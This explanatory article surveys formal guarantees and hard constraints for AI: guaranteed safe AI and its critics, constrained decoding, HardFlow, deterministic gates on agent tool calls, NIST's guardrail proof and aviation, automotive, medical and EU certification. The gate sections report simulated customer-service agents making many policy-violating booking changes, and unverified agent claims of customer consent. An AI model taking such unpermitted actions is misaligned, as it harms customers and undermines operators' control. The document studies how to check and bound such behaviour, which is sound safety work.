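Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to much more capable AI systems. Their proposal, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- The world model predicts the effects of each output and states how uncertain they are.
- The safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

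"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades specifications from level 0, meaning no specification, to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in every situation. Hand-written rules for a few manageable safety properties are level 3, and the paper notes that control engineers write such rules routinely. For self-driving cars, it proposes using a rulebook like Censi and colleagues' as the specification.

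They also show how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the chance of meeting the specification in the real world is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of one in a thousand and ten steps a second, the guaranteed chance of no violation over 100 seconds is only 37%. Raising it to 99% would require an ε of about one in 100,000.

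### The critics and the replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete symbolic rules for proving things about the real world. Even with such rules, software would need very accurate data about the starting conditions. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model can give 50 degrees as an upper limit on a temperature, and engineers can rely on that limit without predicting the temperature itself.

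Such caution can also rule out useful technology. Ammann suggests that software could clear a virus as harmless by checking that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. She acknowledges that the same test would block some useful gene therapies. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's reply, calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build models that are both reliably cautious and informative enough to be useful.

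Critics also doubt that anyone can specify safety in an open environment. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that engineers can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but not that it will never trigger an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet. To prove that, they would first have to describe every way the program could harm any other system.

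Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replies that his aim is to protect the infrastructure. Engineers would design the database so that attackers of a specified type provably could not break it. They would not have to prove anything about the programs that might contact it. This makes the problem easier to state, but it protects only systems that engineers have rebuilt this way.

The dispute over DNA synthesis machines is similar. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that the proposal was for a biosafety board to approve a list of sequences, and for the machine to be provably unable to make any others. Engineers can enforce this rule, but it is a proxy for safety because it depends on the board having approved the right sequences.

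Hatfield-Dodds also argues that large models have far too many parameters to analyse. Ammann largely agrees, but says that the proposal does not require analysing them, because the verifier checks the model's outputs. She accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, since natural language is too open to specify, and recommends it for well-understood areas such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to show that the method is feasible, but to the dangers of advanced AI in general to show why it matters. He calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair so soon after the proposal appeared.

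### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt at such a demonstration. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million. Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, its first director. It began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to use advanced AI under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains, to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifier.

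Much of the early work was theoretical. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists research on languages for writing world models and specifications, and on proof methods for conditions over time. In more practical work, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned strand of machine learning research. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills without it. ARIA moved £18 million from this strand to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems, though existing projects could finish. Cybersecurity became its main application, and Dalrymple's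 leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

ARIA said it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber threats. It did not report that physical systems had proved too hard to specify, so the change does not confirm the critics' view. But the programme has moved towards the kinds of software that Dodds considers easiest to specify, and away from the cases that would test the critics' main claim.

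*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the programme's revised plan, sets out goals but reports no measured results from an AI system operating under such a guarantee. Its main evidence comes from an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Those tests showed that verified software can resist intruders, but they did not require anyone to specify what safe flying is.

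Ammann also expects people's work to change as AI does more of the proving. Trust will then depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

### Which criticisms apply to narrow systems?

Many of these objections concern systems that could do almost anything, and they are weaker when applied to a machine with one job and a few rules.

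| Criticism | Cap on each insulin dose | Filter that keeps a car from hitting obstacles | Ban on harmful advice from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network is too large to analyse | Does not matter, because the cap applies to the output | Does not matter, because the filter checks each action | Matters, unless a separate check can judge the advice |
| The world model may be wrong | Cannot break the cap, but the cap may be unsafe for a patient | Can cause a crash | Can make harmful advice look harmless |
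| Nobody can write the rule precisely | Does not apply | Applies to some rules, such as exceptions for a blocked lane | Applies |
| The rule may leave out some harms | Applies | Applies | Applies |

A theoretical objection also weakens when the problem is small. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits, partly because verifying its own meaning is an NP-complete task for a system, even in simplified forms. That result concerns the hardest large cases, and an engineer can still check that one number stays within a cap.

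Any system's rules can leave things out. An insulin pump limited to 10 units per dose could deliver ten such doses in an hour without breaking its rule. A limit on the total over several hours would close that gap, but the right total differs between a small child and a large adult. Doctors and engineers have a good chance of finding such gaps because the pump only delivers insulin, so they can work through the ways too much or too little would hurt someone.

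Engineers can also look for conflicts between rules in advance. If one rule sets a minimum background dose and another blocks all insulin when glucose is low, no dose satisfies both when glucose is low. The engineers can see this by reading the two rules side by side, and a doctor can decide before anyone uses the pump that the block should take priority.

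## Can generative models and AI agents be held to requirements in the same way?

A programmer can cap the single number that an insulin pump's software outputs, but a language model can write almost anything, so its designers cannot describe all its acceptable outputs in a few formulas. They can still enforce rules, but only ones that a program can check. These rules can be applied while the model writes text, while it generates a plan or a design, or just before other software carries out an action it has requested.

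### Removing forbidden tokens

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or symbols. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Grammar-constrained decoding adds a grammar, a formal description of the permitted texts, and changes each step as follows:

1. A parser works out which tokens can come next in a permitted text.
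2. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is known as masking.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks a token and adds it to the text.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft medication orders. The grammar requires a drug from the hospital's list and a dose in whole milligrams. For the antibiotic amoxicillin, it permits 250 to 500 mg. The model has written

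`{"drug": "amoxicillin", "dose_mg":`

and the first digit of the dose comes next. If each digit is a separate token, the model might give 5 a probability of 0.5, 2 a probability of 0.3, 9 a probability of 0.15 and 1 a probability of 0.05. A permitted dose has to start with 2, 3, 4 or 5, so the software removes 9 and 1. Z is then 0.8, and the probabilities of 5 and 2 rise to 0.625 and 0.375. If the software picks 5, the grammar allows only a 0, then another 0, and then the end of the number. The order is for 500 mg, and no prompt or training could have made it 900 mg.

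But this patient is allergic to penicillin, and amoxicillin is a type of penicillin. The order could kill the patient even though it has the right format and a permitted dose.

The hospital could add a rule that removes all penicillins from the list when the patient's record shows the allergy, and a program can enforce that too if the record is complete. The program still would not check whether the patient has an infection that needs an antibiotic. The dose range also has to depend on the drug, because 500 mg is an ordinary dose of amoxicillin but would be a massive overdose of digoxin, a heart drug that doctors usually prescribe in doses below 1 mg.

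A grammar can even rule out the right answer. Suppose the allergy is in the prompt, and the model assigns a 95% probability to starting a warning and 5% to the opening bracket of an order. If the grammar permits only orders, masking raises the bracket's probability to 100%. The grammar therefore needs an option such as "refer to pharmacist".

The model also has to finish its text. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that constrained models, especially small ones, sometimes repeat themselves endlessly. If the software cuts off the output at a length limit, the order may be incomplete, and the hospital's system must then reject it.

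### How masking distorts probabilities

One way to get only valid texts is to let the model write freely and discard every invalid result, which preserves the relative probabilities of the valid texts. Masking is much faster, but it changes those probabilities because it checks only one token ahead.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes three digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, under a grammar that requires exactly one 1.

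| Text | Model alone | Discarding invalid texts | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Both digits are valid at the first step, so masking leaves each with a probability of 1/2. After a 1, the only valid ending is 00, so 100 gets a probability of 1/2. After a 0, two texts share the other 1/2. In a longer example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a text that should have a probability of 1/17 gets 1/2.

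To correct this exactly, the software would have to weight each token by the chance that the model would then complete a valid text. That requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and there are usually far too many to compute.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the distortion at a single step as log(1/Z), which is about 0.22 in the dose example and about 3.0 when masking removes the allergy warning. The paper proposes letting the model write an unconstrained draft first. Given this draft, the model assigns the permitted tokens a higher probability, so masking changes less.

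### Does masking make answers worse?

Several studies since 2024 have found that language models are less accurate when they must reason in a structured format such as JSON, which the order above uses. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of this loss to differences in prompts and formats rather than to masking.

They prove that masking cannot make the right answer less likely, as long as the grammar permits that answer and the reasoning before it stays the same:

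probability with masking = probability without masking / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … )

Each Z is at most 1, so masking never lowers a valid text's probability. In the table, masking raises all three valid texts above 1/8 but still distorts their probabilities, because 001 and 010 get less than the 1/3 they would have if the software discarded invalid texts.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. Six models reasoned freely, and then a further step extracted the answer. Requiring exactly four letters in that step raised accuracy for all six, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. When the same six models had to reason inside JSON, four scored 13 to 21 points lower than with free reasoning, although both versions used masking.

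In the study, limiting which answers were possible improved results by up to 17.4%. Constraining the reasoning was riskier. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it reduced one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%. The study used only simple formats, so its results may not hold for a long medical form. For the hospital, the results support letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final order.

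### HardFlow: constraining a whole plan

Other generative models turn random numbers into a whole image, design or robot path. A flow-matching model does this in small steps, following directions it has learned from examples. WebWire's *New method enables AI for safety-critical situations* explains that an almost correct result may not be enough, because a robot crossing a factory floor could hit a worker.

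An engineer could project the finished path onto the constraints, as a projection layer does, but a large correction may produce a poor path. The engineer could instead correct the path after every step, but the early versions are mostly noise, and forcing them to avoid obstacles can steer the model away from good solutions.

Li, Alim and Azizan (2025), in *HardFlow*, enforce the constraints on the predicted final result instead. Azizan also co-wrote HardNet. Their method works with a model that is already trained, and repeats these steps:

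1. The model takes its usual step.
2. The software estimates the finished path and the noise it came from.
3. A solver looks for a path that meets every constraint, stays close to the estimate and keeps some cost low, such as the path's length.
4. The software calculates the next partial path as t × corrected path + (1 − t) × estimated noise, where t rises from 0 to 1.

At the last step, t is 1, so the noise term disappears and the output is the solver's path. Li and colleagues prove that this path meets the constraints if any path does, provided the solver succeeds. The guarantee comes from the last step, and the earlier steps help the model reach a better path.

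The next table shows the share of 50 trials that had no violations in each of three simulated tasks. In the robot arm task, the arm had to avoid obstacles that were absent from the training data. In the fluid task, the model had to control a simplified flow without exceeding limits that changed over time.

| Method | Robot arm | Maze | Fluid control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 6% | 2% | 0% |
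| Penalty for violations | 18% | 88% | 64% |
| Projection after every step | 46% | 22% | 100% |
| Projection in later steps only | 76% | 30% | 100% |
| HardFlow | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With HardFlow, the robot arm also reached the target in fewer steps, an average of 52.5 compared with about 67 for the two projection methods. Generating a path took 0.19 seconds, about three times as long as without constraints.

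By the rule of three, 50 trials without a collision show only that the collision rate is probably below 6%. The proof covers the planned path, but the arm's actual movement depends on a dynamics model that the researchers fitted to data. Projecting after every step also ends with a correction that should make the plan feasible, yet the arm crashed in 54% of those trials. Either the solver failed to find a permitted plan or the arm did not move as planned.

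In a fourth task, the model edited photographs of faces, for example to make them look older or angrier. HardFlow kept the measured difference from the original within a set limit in every edit of 200 photographs. But another neural network provides this measurement, which is only a proxy for whether the picture still shows the same person. One rival method usually met the limit and scored reasonably well for matching the instructions, but its pictures were visibly worse.

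### Checks on an agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as functions that look up a booking or issue a refund. The model writes a request, and ordinary software carries it out. Developers can put a deterministic check, or gate, between the two:

check(tool, details of the request, known facts) → allow or block

The gate is a safety filter for software actions. For medication orders, it could block any dose above a limit and any order that no doctor has approved.

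*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a system that turns a written policy into such a gate. A language model first translates each clause into candidate rules. A program then repairs or rejects rules that could not work, and no language model takes part in the checks afterwards. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so it ignores an agent's statement that a customer has agreed to a cancellation.

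They tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline and an online shop, using an open model with 26 billion parameters. They used a separate set of handwritten rules to measure how often the agent's changes to bookings and orders broke the policy.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
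| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Neither difference in overall task completion was statistically significant. In the airline test, the agent made a third as many changes with the gate as without it, but it did not complete fewer tasks, because most of the changes it made without the gate were forbidden.

The size of the improvement depends partly on how the policy is interpreted. The handwritten rules require a new "yes" from the customer for every change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the gate fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the shop's gain in tasks completed without a violation almost disappears.

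The gate lacked some rules that a program could have checked. Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 concerned where a refund may go or the exchange of an item for itself, and the system had created no rule for either. Yu and colleagues judged that a program could not check whether the agent had properly listed the details of a change before asking for confirmation, as the policy requires. They also left out rules about what the agent may say, because the gate checks only tool requests.

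Translating the policy also caused errors. The rule "authenticate the user before any action" became a block on every tool, including the two that authenticate users, so no conversation could have succeeded. The program caught this error. In a test on a telephone company's policy, an instruction to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. This rule was technically workable, so Yu and colleagues found the mistake only by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

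Handwritten gates can be wrong too. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four gates for the same airline benchmark and raised task completion from 29.6% to 42.0% with GPT-4o mini, a small model. In a wider audit, all 161 blocks by the cancellation gate were correct, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks prevented a change that the correct solution required. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, the gates blocked actions about half as often and raised completion from 61.2% to 71.6%.

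A block gives the agent no guidance on how to finish the job, and in one task the gate kept blocking the agent, which failed every time. Reddy and colleagues also designed their software to let a request through if the gate crashed. That avoids needless blocks, but a hospital would want requests blocked in that case.

### What NIST's proof shows

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof about AI guardrails by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. NIST quotes him as saying that "no finite set of guardrails" is "universally robust against adversarial prompts", meaning prompts written to get around a system's rules.

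Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. The main theorem assumes prompts of any length, unlimited computing power and a policy that forbids infinitely many prompts. A checker accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. For a forbidden prompt x and a number n, the statement is:

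"every program that outputs x is longer than n bits"

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement must be true for some forbidden prompts. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. A short program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt. This program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number for its other instructions. For large n it is shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement the checker has just verified. So there are true statements of this form that the checker cannot verify.

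A second theorem covers prompts of limited length. It assumes that there are far fewer rules than possible prompts, and that the system has every program that can output a prompt of that length.

The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. The main theorem would apply even to a filter that stopped every attack by blocking every prompt. The theorem therefore cannot show by itself that a harmful prompt will always get through. The search in the proof also requires a program that can list the forbidden prompts, which is what a good filter would need.

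The practical conclusion is better supported. Vassilev points out that people can express the same intention in endless ways, and cites a public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. NIST's advice, which is sensible even without the theorem, is to keep looking for new attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when they fail.

Vassilev counts safety interlocks and approval procedures as guardrails, but the proof does not show that a prompt can defeat a narrow rule such as a dose limit. The rule compares two numbers, so no wording can make a dose of 900 pass a limit of 500. The limit holds as long as the model cannot alter it or reach the pharmacy by another route. A misleading prompt could still make the model order a permitted dose for the wrong patient.

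### Which requirements can a program check?

| Requirement | Medication example | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The order names a drug and a dose | Yes, once the text is complete |
| Range | The dose is between 250 and 500 mg | Yes, but people have to choose the right limits |
| Permission | A doctor has approved the order | Yes, if the record of approvals is accurate |
| Truth | The patient has a bacterial infection | Only if it can look up or calculate the answer |
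| Relevance | The order treats the problem the patient came in with | Not in general |
| Harmlessness | The drug will not hurt this patient | Not in general, though it can check for known hazards such as a recorded allergy |

Developers can ask another language model to judge truth, relevance and harmlessness, but its judgements can be wrong too. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 159 of their agents' changes against the clauses in the handwritten rules, and it disagreed with the rule-based checker on 77. Most of the disagreements were about how to interpret the policy, but in 30 cases the records showed that the language model had made a factual error. Four times, it concluded that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation deadline, which a program could have checked by subtracting the booking time from the current time.

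## What evidence do certifiers and regulators accept?

Companies that build a dose limit or a collision filter into a product usually have to persuade a regulator that the whole product is safe enough. A proof counts as evidence for the claim it establishes. In aviation it can replace some tests, but the main rules and standards for aircraft, cars and medical devices do not let a proof about one constraint replace all testing. Companies also need evidence about sensors, operating conditions and performance in use.

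### Failure-rate targets in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) require manufacturers to classify each possible failure by its worst effect. For large aeroplanes, official guidance sets a maximum average probability for each class.

| Worst effect of the failure | Assurance level | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
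| Catastrophic, usually with many deaths | A | 1 in a billion |
| Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | B | 1 in 10 million |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 |
| None | E | No target |

Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail from records of similar valves. Software does not wear out, and its faults are design mistakes, so the guidance does not assign it a failure rate. Instead, developers follow DO-178C, a standard with 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D. They write down requirements, trace each one to the code and test the code against it. Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, so regulators accept a disciplined process instead of statistical evidence.

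Since 2011, a supplement called DO-333 has let developers meet some of these objectives with formal proofs instead of tests. They must justify the method and its assumptions, and still run tests on the type of computer used in the aircraft. The FAA and EASA recognise the supplement, but it was designed for software that people write to meet explicit requirements.

### Why learned components do not fit

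The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, concludes that existing software guidance "is not adequate to address learned AI implementations". According to the roadmap, engineers working on a conventional design derive each detailed requirement from a more general one and can explain the connection, but the most detailed description of a neural network's behaviour is a list of parameters, which nobody derived from a requirement.

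Coverage testing is also much less useful for neural networks. For level A software, tests must exercise every decision in the code. A network performs largely the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a few tests can run nearly all its code but reveal little about its behaviour.

AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by aircraft manufacturers and suppliers, the FAA and NASA, likewise cites a "lack of explicitly specified functional behavior" as the problem. A hard constraint partly solves this problem because engineers can trace the constraint to particular lines of code and test them in the usual way, but the network's outputs within the feasible set remain as hard to trace as before.

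### What EASA and the FAA ask for

In March 2024, EASA published its main guidance on machine learning, the second issue of a concept paper. The paper is not binding, but EASA can apply it to individual projects. At first, EASA will accept only learned components that contain no items at level A or B.

EASA also wants more statistical evidence than it does for conventional software. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, developers should:

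1. List the ways in which the learned component can fail.
2. Measure its errors on test data and convert them into a probability for each type of failure.
3. Add a margin, because the component may do worse on new data than on the data used to develop it.
4. Work out how the software that processes its outputs changes these probabilities.
5. Find the conditions in which errors are most common, and restrict or redesign the system accordingly.

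The fourth step can matter a great deal. A network that misreads one camera image in 1,000 and receives ten images a second would make about 36 errors an hour, while the target for a major failure is one in 100,000 hours. Software that compares successive images can reject isolated errors, but not one that persists for several seconds. EASA warns that the estimated errors are averages and acknowledges that they are difficult to relate to the probabilities in a safety assessment.

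Developers must also define the conditions in which the component is meant to work and detect inputs from outside them. When the system detects such an input, it has to stay safe without relying on the model's normal output. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that no gaps remain within the defined conditions, and suggests dividing them into small blocks and checking each one. The number of blocks grows quickly, from 1,000 for three variables divided into ten ranges each to a trillion for twelve.

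EASA's newer documents are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by August 12. The draft adds reinforcement learning, software that reasons with written rules, and systems that work with little or no human supervision. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still described the specifications and the third issue as proposals.

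An industry group is also writing a standard for certifying machine learning, known in Europe as ED-324. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) lists it as open for consultation in 2025. In August 2026, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues still called the American version "forthcoming" in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.

The FAA's roadmap sets no new requirements. The agency expects its existing regulations to be adequate for models that do not change in service, because those regulations already require every system to do its job and limit the effects of failures. But the FAA lacks an agreed method for showing that a learned component complies. For now, it decides what evidence to accept project by project, preferably starting with low-risk uses. The roadmap scheduled papers on particular uses for early 2026 but set no date for general guidance.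 It suggested that methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029. It leaves models that keep learning during service for further research.

### Checking every input

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center found a way to meet some of EASA's objectives without estimating an error rate. They worked with simplified versions of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. As in the earlier work on ACAS Xu, they trained small networks (49 here) to imitate a large table of advice. They then ran each network on every table entry it was meant to reproduce, about 39 million in total.

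The networks gave the right advice for an average of 99.65% of entries for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77% for vertical ones. A smaller table stores the remaining entries, and the software checks it before using a network's answer. The combined system therefore agrees with the original table on every entry, whatever values training gives the parameters, although a badly trained network makes the smaller table larger. The horizontal system takes up about 5 megabytes and the vertical one about 223, compared with at least 4 gigabytes for the original table.

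EASA's guidance calls for a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data, but the known mathematical bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that their system's error is zero and therefore that it meets this objective by construction. EASA has not approved a system on this basis.

The guarantee covers only the values listed in the table. In flight, the software rounds each measurement to the nearest listed value, so a pilot may get advice that is correct for a slightly different situation. Any error in the original table would also remain. The simplified horizontal system fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second and has about 54,000 entries for each network. Covering the full range of conditions would require roughly 1.2 billion.

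The method suits systems with a few numerical inputs. A system that took black-and-white images of even 10 by 10 pixels would have about 10³⁰ possible inputs, far too many to check.

### Bounding a function that nobody can certify

Instead of certifying the learned component, engineers can certify the parts that supervise it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269, applies runtime assurance in this way. It has four trusted parts:

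- an input manager, which checks the data from the sensors
- a safety monitor, which watches for dangerous behaviour
- a recovery function, which serves as the backup controller
- a switch, which transfers control to it

F3269 is an active industry standard written mainly for drones, and its appendices cover a ground-collision avoidance system like Auto GCAS and a machine-learning autopilot. ASTM describes runtime assurance as an alternative to conventional assurance for the untrusted function, which engineers may then be able to update with few certification changes.

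The supervising parts still need conventional assurance. In *ASTM F3269*, a paper on a draft of the standard's 2021 edition, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that if a failure of the learned function would call for level A assurance, the parts that bound it must meet level A too. In every condition where the learned function may operate, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must add it or prohibit operation in that condition. ASTM counts any violation of the safety bounds as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system.

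Test statistics can show how often a learned autopilot needs rescuing, while design assurance can support the parts that supervise it. Suppose tests show that the autopilot needs rescuing no more than once in 1,000 flight hours. To meet a target of one catastrophe in a billion hours, the supervising parts may fail in at most one rescue in a million. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take 3 million rescues without a failure, so the supervising parts need assurance from their design.

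The calculation also assumes that failures of the autopilot and its monitor are independent. Ice on a shared sensor could mislead both at once. EASA therefore wants developers who rely on independent parts to check that the parts' errors are uncorrelated. AVSI says a simple monitor can maintain adequate safety only if it detects dangerous behaviour and intervenes in time.

Following F3269 does not guarantee approval. In its roadmap, the FAA treats runtime assurance for learned systems as a research topic and asks why engineers would use a guaranteed system only as a backup instead of letting it fly the aircraft. One possible reason is that a recovery function, as Nagarajan and colleagues describe it, must be safe but may perform less well, like an autopilot that only returns the aircraft to level flight and so cannot deliver a parcel.

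As of June 2026, the abstract of *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research from 2021 to 2024, still described "uncertainty around how to employ" AI and machine learning "and certify them confidently".

### Road vehicles

Car manufacturers use three ISO documents, which are voluntary unless a regulation or contract requires them. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken circuit or a programming error. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because the design is inadequate for the situation. In the 2018 Tempe crash, for example, the radar detected the pedestrian but the software misinterpreted her movement. ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) adds guidance on evidence for AI components, including their training data, testing and monitoring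 in use. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement to publish than a full standard.

Companies often combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The braking filter described earlier, which assumes that a car can slow at 5 m/s², would support only part of the argument.

| Claim | Main evidence | Most relevant standard |
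|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks every command that breaks its braking condition | Proof, code review and tests | ISO 26262 |
| A computer fault cannot silently disable the filter | Analysis of hardware failures and tests with deliberate faults | ISO 26262 |
| The car can slow at 5 m/s² wherever it may drive | Track tests and limits on weather and roads | ISO 21448 |
| The vision network detects obstacles early enough | Tests on representative data | ISO/PAS 8800 |
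| The braking condition covers the important hazards | Analysis of scenarios, road tests and incident reports | ISO 21448 |

The hard constraint establishes only the first claim, and the car may still hit someone if any of the others is false. Even for the first claim, ISO 26262 treats a proof as an addition to testing. It highly recommends requirements-based tests at all four of its risk levels, but recommends formal verification of software units only at the two highest.

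United Nations Regulation 157, in force since 2021, shows how a legal rule can combine a formula with tests. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways in countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision provided that the time left before impact is at least

closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.18 seconds. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes braking at 6 m/s². The limit applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Engineers could build this limit into a safety filter, but the regulation would still require an audit of the manufacturer's safety evidence, track tests and a drive in real traffic.

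### An insulin pump with fixed limits

In December 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Control-IQ, software from Tandem Diabetes Care that adjusts an insulin pump using readings from a glucose sensor. It uses a hand-designed model rather than a trained network. When it predicts glucose above 180 mg/dL in half an hour, it can give 60% of the calculated correction dose, up to 6 units, at most once an hour. It stops background insulin if it predicts glucose below 70 mg/dL.

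As in the earlier insulin example, a faulty sensor can still make a permitted dose dangerous. Suppose the true glucose level is 100 mg/dL, but the sensor reads 400 and the software predicts no change. With a target of 110, Control-IQ would give about 3.5 units of insulin to a patient whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit. This dose is well under the cap, but it would cause severe hypoglycaemia without food or other treatment.

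The FDA also reviewed a clinical trial in which Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to Control-IQ or to a pump and sensor without automatic control. Over six months, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% among the 112 people using Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, but one person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin.

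None of 112 people in the trial had severe hypoglycaemia, but by the rule of three this shows only that the six-month risk is probably below about 2.7%. The trial measured the benefit for typical users and was too small to rule out rare harms. A dose cap limits the damage from some rare errors, but it is not evidence that patients will be healthier.

The FDA's rule for later devices of this type requires manufacturers to provide clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic use, as well as a study of how people operate the device. It also requires a strategy for reliable communication between the pump, the sensor and the software.

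### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lives. Developers must state each system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". They may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A safety filter with a backup controller fits that description, but the Act does not require one and sets no numerical failure rate.

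The Act has been in force since August 2024, but these duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

For aircraft and cars, the Act instead leaves detailed requirements to the laws for each sector. Legislators must take the Act's duties for high-risk systems into account when they write new rules under those laws. EASA's proposed specifications are part of this process for aviation.

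Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, developers must test a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into service, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The article makes no exception for systems with a proven constraint. A company could use a proof to support its claim that its software will never exceed a dose limit, but it would still have to set a threshold for how often doses within that limit may be wrong, and test against it.
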